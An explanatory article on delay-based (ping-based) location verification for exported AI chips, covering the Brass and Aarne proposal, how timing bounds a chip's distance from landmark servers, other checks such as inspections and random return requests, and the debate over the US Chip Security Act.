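# Chip location verification: using signal delay to check where AI chips are

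## How signal delay shows where a chip can and cannot be

Chip location verification means checking an AI chip's location in a way that its holder cannot easily falsify. The best-known form, delay-based location verification (also called ping-based), times a chip's replies to servers at known places. No signal travels faster than light, so a fast enough reply shows that the chip is near the server, and therefore not in a distant country to which US law bans its export. The proposal is a response to US export controls on the chips used to train and run advanced AI, and to how little the US government learns about those chips after they are sold.

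### What the export controls forbid

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports of its most advanced AI chips to China by requiring a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls. Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the agency decides case by case whether Nvidia's H200 and chips of similar or lesser power may go to China, and it starts from a presumption of refusal for anything stronger. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), the US government approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, and Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from that generation in one quarter before it halted shipments in November 2026. A chip in Shanghai may therefore be there legally, so a location check is of little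 use without a record of where that chip is supposed to be.

The controls also reach beyond China. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS cited the risk of diversion, which means moving a controlled chip to a place or user that its export terms forbid. The same rule requires a licence for chips bound for any data centre in the world that provides large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China. A location check would not detect a breach of that provision if the chip stayed in place.

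BIS loses track of chips because of how they are made and sold. As Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), explained to Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026), American companies design most of the chips, but factories abroad make them, so US officers have few chances to intercept a shipment. The designers often do not sell to the final user either. A chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller, and each sale gives smugglers an opportunity. Sellers also have little legal reason to keep track of the chips, because Nvidia and the server builders are not liable for what a reseller does unless they know that it intends to divert them (Avellar and Grunewald, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, 2026). BIS has export filings, but these total past shipments and do not show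 which chips are in a given building today.

### Timing a signed reply

In *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), a paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Asher Brass and Onni Aarne worked out how timing could fill this gap. Their scheme relies on attestation, in which a chip proves its identity with a secret key stored inside it. It also needs landmark servers, which are trusted servers at known places, each with a good clock and a fast connection.

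To begin a check, the landmark server sends the chip a random number as a challenge and starts its clock. The chip signs the number with its secret key and returns the signature. When the reply arrives, the server stops the clock and confirms that only that chip could have produced the signature. The elapsed time is the round-trip time.

Because the random number is new each time, the holder cannot replay an old reply or have the chip sign its answers in advance. The signature prevents another machine from answering in the chip's place. An ordinary ping, the small test message that network engineers send to see whether a machine is reachable, carries no proof of which machine answered it, so a smuggler could have a cheap computer in Tokyo answer for a chip in Shanghai. If the reply needs a signature, the computer in Tokyo has to forward the challenge to Shanghai and wait for the chip to sign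 it, which lengthens the round-trip time. All of this assumes that the key stays in the chip. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026), Tee and Happel doubt that it would if an adversary had physical access to the hardware.

The chip does not need an accurate clock, because the server can measure the delay with its own. Brass and Aarne also consider a version in which the chip sends the current time with its message, but this requires secure timekeeping on the chip, which brings other problems.

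Turning the time into a distance takes one multiplication. Light travels about 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum and about two-thirds of that, 200 km, in the glass of a fibre-optic cable. If D is the greatest possible distance between chip and server, then

D = one-way time in milliseconds × 200 km

or, since a server in practice measures the trip there and back,

D = (round-trip time − processing time) × 100 km.

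Processing time is how long the chip takes to produce its signature. The server should subtract only the time the chip is certain to have taken, because subtracting too much would make D too small and could approve a chip that is actually farther away. Subtracting nothing is always safe, but it adds 100 km to D for every millisecond of signing.

The figure of 200 km assumes that the signal travels through ordinary fibre. Radio and laser links through air or space are faster, and no signal can exceed the speed of light in a vacuum, which would make D 50% larger. Brass and Aarne considered using the vacuum speed throughout. But internet traffic takes detours and waits in queues, so a chip quite close to a landmark may still reply too slowly to pass the stricter test. After some trials with real ping times, they thought this might happen in more than half of cases, and they used the fibre speed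 in their examples.

### Osaka, Tokyo and Shanghai

In Brass and Aarne's main example, a Japanese company has bought a controlled chip, and there is a landmark server in Osaka. In one version, the company installs the chip in central Tokyo. Real traffic between data centres in the two cities takes 4.665 milliseconds one way. At 200 km per millisecond, a signal covers 933 km in that time, so the chip must be within 933 km of Osaka. Brass and Aarne conclude that it is implausible that the chip is in China.

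"Implausible" is the right word because the margin is thin. The nearest Chinese territory to Osaka is about 960 km away, in the corner of Jilin province that borders Russia and North Korea. If the signal travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum, the same reply would put the chip within 1,400 km, a range that includes part of north-eastern China. Even the smaller circle covers much of North Korea, which is also under embargo. The paper treats a chip there as a theoretical possibility but sets it aside, because a signal from a country so poorly connected to the internet could hardly reach Osaka in under five milliseconds. Much of the difficulty comes from the set-up, which has no landmark in Tokyo. Using a server in the same city as the chip would give a far smaller circle.

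In the other version, the company quietly resells the chip to a restricted Chinese buyer, who installs it in Shanghai. The one-way time to Osaka rises to 24.24 milliseconds, so the chip could be up to 4,848 km away. A circle of that radius includes Japan, both Koreas and most of China. Because the measurement cannot rule out that the chip is in China, the paper recommends that regulators investigate.

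They do not conclude that the chip is in China, and the measurement would not support that conclusion, because a slow reply does not by itself show that a chip is far away. Shanghai is less than 1,400 km from Osaka, a distance that light in a straight fibre would cover in about seven milliseconds. The other 17 or so milliseconds come from indirect routes and equipment along the way, and a bad connection could add as much delay for a chip in Tokyo. Brass and Aarne report that messages from Seoul take an average of 356 milliseconds to reach Shanghai and return, and 349 to reach Bratislava and return, although Bratislava is about nine times further away.

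This lopsidedness also makes the method hard to cheat. Anyone who holds a chip can slow its replies, but that only widens the circle of places where it could be, and a wider circle never clears a chip. To be falsely cleared, a chip's replies would have to arrive sooner than the public internet would carry them, for instance over a private fibre line, and even then they could not travel faster than light.

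### Combining several landmarks

One landmark server places the chip within a circle, and a second narrows its location to the area where two circles overlap. Suppose two servers are 1,000 km apart, and the replies place a chip within 700 km of one and 600 km of the other. The overlap is a lens 300 km thick and about 830 km long. A third server, off to the side, would shorten it. If the circles do not overlap at all, one of the assumptions has failed. Perhaps a message travelled faster than ordinary fibre allows, or a server reported a false time.

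Each reply gives only a maximum distance, so the circles enclose a region rather than meeting at a point. The method is often called triangulation, which suggests more precision than it delivers, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) accordingly rates it as relatively low in precision. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a more precise approach, which uses each landmark's past measurements to estimate how likely the chip is to be in each region and then picks the likeliest. With well-placed landmarks, recent delay-based methods have brought the median error below 10 km. But the result is an estimate that depends on the network behaving as it did before, so the maximum distances, though less precise, are more reliable evidence against people who have a reason to interfere with the network.

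### Finding a chip and clearing a chip

The precision a regulator needs depends on what it wants to know, and Brass and Aarne distinguish two tasks. One, which they call the General Geolocation Problem, is to find a chip anywhere in the world with no prior idea of where it might be. A solution would help to trace stolen chips or to spot a large cluster of chips that might be training a powerful AI model, though spotting a cluster would require accuracy to within a few kilometres. Brass and Aarne regard this problem as unsolved against a capable opponent.

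The Anti-Smuggling Geolocation Problem is the much narrower problem of showing that a chip is *not* in a restricted country. Solving it doesn't require a map of likely positions. One fast reply to one well-placed server is enough if D is smaller than the distance from that server to the nearest restricted territory. The authors thought a solution was probably worth adding to chips as soon as possible.

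The closer a server is to a country, the faster the round trip must be to show that a chip is outside that country. Sydney is more than 7,000 km from China, so a round trip of 70 milliseconds to a server there could show that a chip is not in China, and an ordinary connection within Australia would easily be fast enough. Seoul is roughly 350 km from the nearest part of China, so the limit there is about 3.5 milliseconds. Gdańsk in Poland is less than 100 km from the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad, so a chip there would have to receive the challenge, sign it and return the answer in under a millisecond to show that it is not in Russia, unless the server made an allowance for the signing.

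Landmarks therefore need to be dense only near the borders that matter. Brass and Aarne suggest that several servers each would be enough for North America, South America, Africa, Australia and western Europe, while in East Asia, eastern Europe and parts of South-East Asia each server might cover one big city or its surroundings. They estimate a total of several dozen servers at most. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) cites research finding that fewer than five hundred could give good accuracy across the globe.

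### Why not GPS or an internet address?

Brass and Aarne rejected two methods more familiar than signal timing, GPS and internet addresses, because they are too easy to fake. GPS can locate a phone to within a few metres, far more precisely than signal timing can, and a visitor's internet address is usually enough for a website to guess their country. But civilian GPS signals are not encrypted, and a receiver cannot distinguish a genuine signal from a stronger imitation. One group of researchers built a working forgery device for about $200. Military signals are encrypted, but commercial users cannot use them, and receivers that resist forgery need extra parts for which an AI chip has little room. GPS reception can also be poor in data centres, which are full of metal and electrical interference and whose walls often block satellite signals.

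Address lookup is easier to defeat. It shows where a connection appears to enter the internet, and a virtual private network or other relay can move that point to another continent. Methods that use nearby Wi-Fi routers or mobile-phone masts have similar weaknesses and would probably require adding an antenna to the chip. These tools may be good enough for a company that fears getting caught and gains little by cheating, but probably not for smugglers.

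CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), a later and broader comparison, reached the same conclusion. It assessed methods of locating chips, including GPS, address lookup, video inspection and inventory software, and found that only ping-based checks and physical inspections were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable.

### Where the idea came from

Researchers were using signal timing to locate computers before AI chips became a concern. Much of the early work was for cloud storage customers whose contracts or national laws required data to stay within certain borders, and who wanted to know whether the provider had moved it somewhere cheaper. Researchers pictured a provider cheating to cut costs, and most of their schemes relied on it not renting a private fibre line to speed up its replies. Later research began to consider more determined cheats. *BFT-PoLoc* (2024), for example, added signatures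 to pings so that a machine could prove its location even when some of the participants lied.

The AI half of the idea came from work on how governments might track computing power. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit and Mauricio Baker each suggested a chip registry, a central record of each chip's serial number, owner and declared location. Early in 2024 Aarne and two colleagues proposed on-chip governance, in which security features built into a chip could limit what it does, for example by slowing it down if its licence to operate lapsed. But a registry is useful only if its entries are accurate, and *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed the lack of any way to know where an exported chip had gone as a key technical problem for enforcement. Brass and Aarne's paper joined the two strands by using the timed reply to test the location recorded in the registry.

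Engineers built a rudimentary version of this kind of location check for Nvidia's H100 chips, according to Avellar and Grunewald. In May 2025, members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which would make some form of location verification compulsory. Nvidia then developed its own software, which uses communication delay as one of its signals. By December 2026, the software covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips, and Nvidia had begun to require newer cloud companies outside the United States to use it, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

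## The case for requiring it: the IAPS proposal and the Chip Security Act

Supporters of a legal requirement argue that smugglers already move large numbers of AI chips into China and that BIS is too small to look for them in person. They think a cheap check is worth having even if a skilled opponent could beat it, because chips often go unchecked otherwise.

### How much smuggling there is

Nobody knows how many AI chips are smuggled into China. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand were smuggled in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. That range is too wide to show whether smuggling is a minor source of computing power for Chinese AI companies or one of their main ones. But even 10,000 chips would be enough to train a capable AI model, so the argument for checking chips' locations does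 not depend on the exact number.

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three men connected with the American server manufacturer Super Micro, including a co-founder, with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald's account of the indictment, the real servers had already gone to China, so the men set out non-working replicas with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers for inspectors to find. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during the inspection. Prosecutors also allege that the men used hair dryers to remove and reattach labels, according to the Washington Examiner opinion piece *Pass the Chip Security Act*.

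Replicas like these can fool an inspector who reads labels, but they could not answer a landmark server's challenge because they have no secret key to sign it with. The real servers might not have answered either, if their new owners kept them off the internet, but the missing responses would have given BIS a reason to ask where they were.

The same article mentions another case from that month, in which prosecutors accused two Americans and a Chinese national of plotting to send China 600 restricted Nvidia chips worth $170 million. That is more than $280,000 per chip, closer to the price of a whole server, so the 600 may well be servers with several chips each.

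Smuggled chips may also have been used to train a leading Chinese model. In February 2026 Bill Huizenga, the Michigan Republican who sponsors the House version of the Chip Security Act, opened a hearing by citing a Reuters report that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled Blackwell chips, the Nvidia generation after the H200 (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *South and Central Asia Subcommittee Chairman Bill Huizenga Delivers Opening Remarks*, 2026).

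BIS has limited means of finding such chips. Avellar and Grunewald describe its budget as small and its technology as outdated. The Trump administration asked Congress for $450 million for BIS for fiscal year 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald think even this would leave a gap. They therefore favour checks in which companies or outside auditors could do much of the work. They argue that such a check can be useful even if it can be beaten, as long as it makes evasion more expensive.

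### The IAPS proposal and its cost

The IAPS paper by Brass and Aarne provided the technical basis for this argument. They concluded that chip designers could probably add delay-based location verification through software alone, using security features the chips already have. They suggested starting with chips at particularly high risk of diversion.

According to the IAPS proposal, the check would probably discourage most people, though not everyone, from trying to fake a chip's location. If regulators also kept a chip registry, it argues, faking locations on a large scale would become impractical for almost anyone except a government. The proposal compares this with the way mobile networks handle stolen phones. A network can refuse to connect a phone whose unique identity number is on a list of stolen handsets.

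A registry would also show when a chip's response time changes. If a chip that has always answered a certain landmark in five milliseconds begins to take twenty, someone may have moved it, or the data centre may have changed its internet connection. Brass and Aarne therefore treat such a change only as grounds for an inquiry. A chip that stops answering would warrant the same response. Brass and Aarne also raise the possibility that regulators might one day disable or slow down a chip whose location they cannot confirm, much as printer makers lock ink cartridges to a region. They leave the details to other work, but remote disabling became one of the most disputed issues in the debate over the Act.

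The case for requiring location verification is also commercial. Brass and Aarne suggested that if the United States could tell where its chips were, it would have less need for export bans or licence requirements covering whole countries. The sponsors of the Chip Security Act took up the same point, and in the bill's opening section they anticipate larger and faster shipments to foreign partners.

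Brass and Aarne thought the scheme would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. In a report that the same institute first published in August 2026, Avellar and Grunewald give a much higher figure. They allow up to $1 million for the firmware (the low-level software on the chip) alone, plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmark servers. They credit these numbers to Brass and Aarne, although the earlier paper's headline figure covers the whole scheme.

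The size of the network probably explains much of the gap. Brass and Aarne envisioned several dozen servers at most, whereas 100 to 500 servers at $25,000 each per year would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million. The top of that range fits the worldwide network in the research that AI Frontiers cited, and a network meant only to catch smuggling could be smaller. But at $25,000 each, even three dozen servers would cost $900,000 a year, so the 2024 budget seems to be based on cheaper servers too.

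Both sums are small for a company of Nvidia's size, but they exclude the cost of investigators to follow up on chips that fail the check.

### Inspections, video and random returns

Timed replies compete with several older and simpler ways of finding out where a chip is. Avellar and Grunewald rate six of them.

| Check | Effectiveness | Intrusiveness | Use in export control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing export documents | Low | Not invasive | Relatively established |
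| On-site inspection | High | Invasive | Established |
| Fixed video cameras | Medium | Relatively invasive, for set-up only | Relatively established |
| Video walkthrough directed by an auditor | Medium | Relatively invasive | Relatively established |
| Random return request | High | Relatively invasive | New |
| Delay-based location verification | High | Not invasive | New |

The ratings are judgements, and the two new methods have no record in export enforcement to support theirs.

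On-site inspectors can look at the hardware, but visits are expensive and take a lot of staff time. After the Super Micro indictment, Avellar and Grunewald recommended that inspectors check the credentials of everyone who meets them, look for signs of tampering on the labels, and test whether the machines work. Switching a chip on and verifying its identity by attestation would be the best confirmation. Inspectors also need a current list of the chips that should be in the building, and BIS does not have one.

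Video inspection costs less. A data centre can install fixed cameras, or an employee can carry a camera through it while an auditor gives directions. AI can now generate convincing live video of a data centre that does not exist, so the auditor should make unpredictable requests, such as asking the employee to hold up a code or open a particular rack. Each fixed camera should be in view of another, which would record anyone tampering with it.

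In a random return request, owners send chips to inspectors, whereas inspectors usually travel to the chips. BIS would pick serial numbers from a registry and give the owners perhaps 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. If a buyer has diverted one chip in ten, a request for just 22 chips has about a 90% chance of including at least one diverted chip.

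The burden on honest owners would be light, since data centres already replace faulty chips. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45% a year. A dishonest owner might send back a copy with the right serial number, or fly the real chip out of China before the deadline. A flight from Shanghai to Singapore takes only about five or six hours, so a 48-hour limit leaves some time for that. Requiring owners to use an established courier, whose records show where a parcel began its journey, would make it harder. US posts abroad would also need secure storage and trained staff, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few places with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

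The IAPS proposal recommends combining the methods, partly because a chip cannot answer a landmark until it is installed and connected to a network, so timing does not cover chips in transit or in a warehouse. Timed replies would run continuously and flag chips that fail to show they are where they should be. Video checks would confirm the results from time to time, and inspectors would visit only when something looked wrong or the export was especially risky. The proposal also cites the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose heavy reliance on visits to individual facilities contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

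Independent auditors could do much of this work for BIS. The United States does not yet have a system for accrediting them.

### What the Act would require

The Chip Security Act has changed a good deal since its sponsors introduced it. The May 2025 text, which AGORA's *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025) reproduces, is short and fairly strict. Most of the later concessions appear in the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a marked-up draft from that July. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version in March 2026. In June, Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) proposed adding another version to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual US defence bill.

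The original bill covers advanced chips already under export control and computers that contain them. Huizenga's June version narrows this to products designed or marketed for data centres and leaves out ordinary central processors and network switches. It imposes no requirements on chips inside the United States.

The original bill gives the Commerce Department 180 days after it becomes law to require "chip security mechanisms that implement location verification" on every covered chip before export. The revised versions allow a year. Under the June text, Commerce would report to Congress within 210 days, propose rules within 270 and finish them by the end of that year. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), Laiba Rehman, a blogger who wants much faster action on AI, objects to the delay and urges Americans to press Commerce to finish well before the legal deadline.

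All the versions limit Commerce to techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the Act becomes law, so it could not insist on technology that is still in development. The larger change concerns what counts as a security mechanism. The original defines the term broadly but requires the mechanism to verify location. The June text asks for reliable verification of whether a chip has gone illegally to a "destination of concern", meaning a country under a US arms embargo or another that Commerce names. It lists four ways to provide it:

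- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site
- periodic attestations from an American company, its subsidiary or another reliable body that all the chips are accounted for
- ping-based location verification through a trusted landmark server
- other mechanisms that Commerce finds can show with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip

(In this list an attestation is a company's statement about its chips, and not the cryptographic proof that a chip produces.)

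The Act would therefore not require delay measurement. Commerce could choose it for some regions or companies and accept something else for others. An American cloud company with a data centre in Malaysia might only have to certify periodically that its chips were all there, if it could show it had kept secure control of them, including during repairs and disposal.

Audits are weaker than they may appear because, as Rehman points out, "periodic" inspections need not be random or unannounced. A company with something to hide could prepare for them, as the Super Micro defendants allegedly did with their dummy servers.

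The duty to report diversion has also become weaker. Under the May 2025 text, licence holders must promptly tell BIS if they obtain credible information that a chip is in the wrong place, has gone to the wrong user or shows signs of tampering. The version that the committee passed in March 2026 would have companies report whenever a mechanism *fails to confirm* that a chip has not gone to a destination of concern, after a reasonable time to check or repair it. This would suit delay measurement, because a slow reply doesn't prove that a chip has been diverted but leaves that possibility open. The March text provides for a rule that "includes" this duty, but the wording in Huizenga's June text is "may include", so Commerce could leave the duty out.

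Both the original and the June version allow Commerce to keep a record of every covered chip's location and current user, and to demand the information it needs from exporters. Such a record would amount to the chip registry that Brass and Aarne wanted, but neither version requires Commerce to create one. Rehman argues that the registry should be compulsory.

Commerce would also have to study further mechanisms. The original bill gives it one year for the study and then, within two more years, it must require any mechanisms it finds appropriate. The revised versions allow two years for the study and say Commerce "may" require the mechanisms. Rehman calculates that improved mechanisms could arrive as late as four years after the Act passes.

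The May 2025 text directs Commerce to study ways to modify the functionality of illicitly acquired chips, which could include disabling them, and ways to verify what work a chip is doing. It does not mention kill switches, which would let someone disable a chip remotely. Huizenga's June version drops both study requirements. It also contains a clause, which first appeared in the July 2025 draft, stating that the Act does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch, geofencing (which stops a chip from working outside a set area) or anything else that may hinder a chip's operation. The Act also does not direct Commerce to require physical changes to hardware. The clause limits only what the Act orders, and Commerce would keep its powers under other export laws.

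The June version would let Commerce waive the requirements if they unduly burden American competitiveness, conflict with national security, and leave a problem with foreign rivals that other export powers have failed to solve. Commerce would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative case.

### The bill's progress through Congress

Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the bill on 9 May 2025, and Huizenga introduced it in the House on 15 May. Huizenga's seven original co-sponsors included Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, and John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House select committee on China, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. The White House's AI Action Plan, published in July, recommended exploring location verification for advanced chips. Moolenaar has since presented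 the bill as a way to carry out that plan, in a statement from the Office of Rep. Huizenga, although exploring a technology is a much smaller commitment than requiring it.

*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (Huizenga, 2025), drafted in August 2025, proposed attaching the Act to that year's NDAA, but the amendment did not become law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee took up the bill on 26 March 2026, a week after the Super Micro indictment, and approved it 42–0. *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that the indictment gave the bill new urgency. The committee's chairman, Brian Mast, argued that a country exporting advanced chips needs confidence that they will not reach the Chinese military (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026).

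Outside Congress, the advocacy group FDD Action endorsed the bill in *H.R. 3447 / S. 1705, Chip Security Act* (2026), which makes a similar case about Chinese AI companies' use of smuggled chips. NBC News reported that some of the firms supporting the bill in June 2026 sell tracking technology, for which the Act could create a market.

The bill was due to go next to the full House, but by the summer its supporters had turned to the NDAA again. In July, a press report reproduced in *Tech* (Office of Sen. Banks, 2026) named it as one of three bills that senators planned to include in their version of the NDAA. The other two were the AI Overwatch Act, which would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act, which would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, notes that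 Congress was trying to tighten controls while the Trump administration was loosening some of them. The House passed its own version of the NDAA on 22 July by 216 votes to 212, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA*.

In August, three conservative groups urged House leaders to include the bills in the final text, but Semafor reported that the White House opposed them. The White House may object more to the ban on chip sales than to location checks, which its own plan had favoured exploring.

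On 3 December 2026, Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the bills for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the bills needed, and that congressional leaders expected to release the defence bill within days. Congress has passed an NDAA every year for more than half a century, so the Act is much more likely to pass as part of the defence bill than alone, though the president must still sign it.

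Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator who supports all three bills, wants every exported chip tagged so that officials can tell which country it goes to. The Act may require less. According to Faisal, it would make the Commerce Department require either location tracking or inventory monitoring, so a company could comply by counting its chips.

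## The case against: objections from chipmakers and from China, and the replies

American chip industry trade groups and the Chinese government oppose the Chip Security Act. Critics argue that the technology is unproven, that the deadline is too short, that tracking would make chips less secure, and that foreign buyers would turn to Chinese suppliers. Nvidia, meanwhile, has decided to require some customers to use its own location tool.

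### Is the technology ready?

In July 2025, the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the technology trade group TechNet and other industry bodies urged the House Foreign Affairs Committee to reconsider the bill's "burdensome" tracking requirements. They wanted a full review of technical feasibility and standards before any legislation. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports their warning that, without such a review, the measures might cost too much and still fail. In March 2026, the SIA called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

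This objection has merit because timing a few chips whose owner is cooperating is much easier than checking hundreds of thousands in dozens of countries. If one chip in a hundred failed because of an ordinary network fault, a fleet of 100,000 would produce 1,000 false alarms, and BIS would struggle to follow them up. Repeating the check would clear many of these, since network congestion may last only a moment, but chips in a data centre with a poor connection would keep failing.

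Supporters can point to a prototype that runs on Nvidia's H100, a chip already in wide use. It uses the H100's attestation feature, and its landmark servers ran on Google Cloud Run, a commercial service that runs customers' programs in Google's data centres. The prototype therefore needed no new chip or purpose-built network. Transformer calls the demonstration successful, while Avellar and Grunewald call the prototype rudimentary. Neither account names the builders or gives the number of chips, the distances or the size of the errors. The prototype is good evidence that an H100 can answer a timed challenge, but not that a regulator could rely on the answers.

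Nvidia's own work is harder for the trade groups to dismiss. In December 2025, the company confirmed that it had built software that could indicate which country a chip was in, and that it had been demonstrating it privately for months. The software would use the time delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers, according to an Nvidia official cited in a Reuters report (*Nvidia Builds Location Verification Tech That Could Help Fight Chip Smuggling*, Deccan Chronicle). Three months after Nvidia's confirmation, the SIA, of which Nvidia is a member, called the mandates potentially infeasible.

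Bill Foster, one of the House bill's co-sponsors, says Nvidia was more positive in private. He told MIT Technology Review on 12 November 2026 that the company's representatives had answered the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm his account, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has an interest in the bill's success, but his account fits what Nvidia had already told Reuters.

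The claim that location verification is infeasible is therefore hard to defend. It is fairer to call it untested, because neither Nvidia's descriptions of its software nor the accounts of the prototype include a trial against an owner who was trying to cheat.

### How long would it take?

Transformer reports that critics called the original bill's 180-day deadline unrealistic because major changes to a chip's architecture typically take two to three years. Later drafts allow a year, but Commerce could spend about nine months of it just proposing the rules. A chipmaker would have to start building its system before it knew exactly what the government wanted.

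Supporters give much shorter estimates because they assume the chips do not need a redesign. James Petrie, a computing security expert at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, cites Nvidia's documentation to argue that its processors already contain the secret key that a location check needs. If so, the remaining work is mostly software, and IAPS estimated that it could take as little as six months.

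Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the scheme would take about a year to set up and require more than a simple software patch. The manufacturer would have to ensure that every chip has a unique key in secure storage, and build a narrow interface between that storage and the rest of the chip. It would then need software that lets the chips respond to landmark servers, and the servers themselves, in or near the main data-centre hubs. Renting cloud servers, as was done in the H100 demonstration, could shorten the server setup. These estimates come from the institute that proposed the scheme, so they may be optimistic.

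Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart are less hopeful in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They consider the harder task of verifying a treaty between governments, where a wealthy state might extract a chip's key in a laboratory and use it to fake the chip's location. They therefore expect the check to need newly manufactured chips, or a second processor added alongside existing ones, and probably better protection against tampering. Most of the verification methods they survey would need years of research first, but they think engineers could develop and test one design for an add-on security processor in under two years and then fit it to existing chips.

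The time estimates differ mainly because they assume different opponents. Developing location verification that works against a smuggling ring might take months, if today's chips protect their keys well enough. A system that works against a government could require new hardware and take several years.

The Act covers only techniques that are already feasible, so Commerce could not order a redesign, and the two-to-three-year figure for a redesign is not a good argument against the deadline. But any location check that companies deliver within a year will depend on the security of the chips they already make.

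### Does a location check open a back door?

In August 2025, Nvidia published a statement opposing kill switches in exported chips, which some US commentators and policymakers had suggested. The company wrote that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" because hackers could use them too. It added that "there is no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor" (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). A hacker who learned how to send the shutdown command could stop many data centres at once, and their owners could do little to prevent it.

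That argument is strong against a kill switch but much weaker against a location check. A kill switch lets an outsider change what a chip does, whereas a landmark server doesn't need to read the customer's data or control the chip. The check does add some risk, because the code that handles the challenge could contain a bug, like any software that accepts messages from a network. But software experts have said that Nvidia could build location verification without weakening its products' security, according to the Reuters report.

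In a December 2025 blog post, Nvidia described a program that customers install themselves and that sends out data about their chips but cannot change how the chips operate. The company promised to publish the program's source code so that outsiders could inspect it. Tom's Hardware pointed out that Nvidia could not switch off its chips even if the data showed that smugglers had taken them to China, though it could probably use the data to work out how they got there.

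A customer might still worry that location checks will lead to kill switches, and there is some basis for this. The June 2026 version of the Act does not require them, but Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in the new year. Under that bill, owners would need a licence to operate an advanced chip, and the chip could not connect until someone had verified the licence. Whoever issued the licences could presumably also refuse or withdraw them. A foreign company that expects to use its chips for years therefore has reason to consider future laws as well as the current Act.

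A location check collects information even if it cannot disable a chip. One timed reply reveals little, but a chip registry that stored these replies would show roughly how many advanced chips a company has in each region, when it connected them and perhaps when it moved them. A competitor or an intelligence service could use this to estimate the company's computing power and see when it was expanding.

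Nvidia's software collects much more. Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)* describes graphs that show customers how heavily each machine is working, how much power it draws and how hot it runs. The service keeps its data for 365 days unless the customer changes the setting. These records could show when a customer was running large jobs. A landmark server needs none of this data to time a signed reply, so Brass and Aarne's simpler scheme would be less intrusive than Nvidia's current tool. Nvidia has not made clear whether BIS will receive any of the data outside its audits, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).

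### Would buyers turn to China?

The commercial objection is that the Act could defeat its own purpose. The US government wants the world to build its AI on American chips. If foreign governments see those chips as surveillance devices, they may buy from Huawei or another Chinese company, and the United States would lose the sales and the ability to check where the chips went. Transformer suggests this fear also explains Nvidia's talk of back doors. Customers who believe a location check weakens a chip may stop buying, whether or not it does.

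Beijing has encouraged that belief. In 2025, as calls for location verification grew in Washington, China's top cybersecurity regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its products contained back doors that would let the United States bypass their security features. Nvidia strongly denied that they did. In July 2026, as Chow reported, Beijing denounced US chip curbs as a threat to global supply chains.

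There is little evidence that the prospect of tracking has reduced Nvidia's sales. Transformer reports the worry but gives no sales figures, and it judged in 2025 that Huawei and other Chinese suppliers were still far behind in quality and scale. The licensed sales that AsiaOne reported show that Chinese companies were willing to buy after the regulator's questioning. This suggests that suspicion alone did not keep buyers away, though it isn't a proper test of the objection because Nvidia's location software was still optional.

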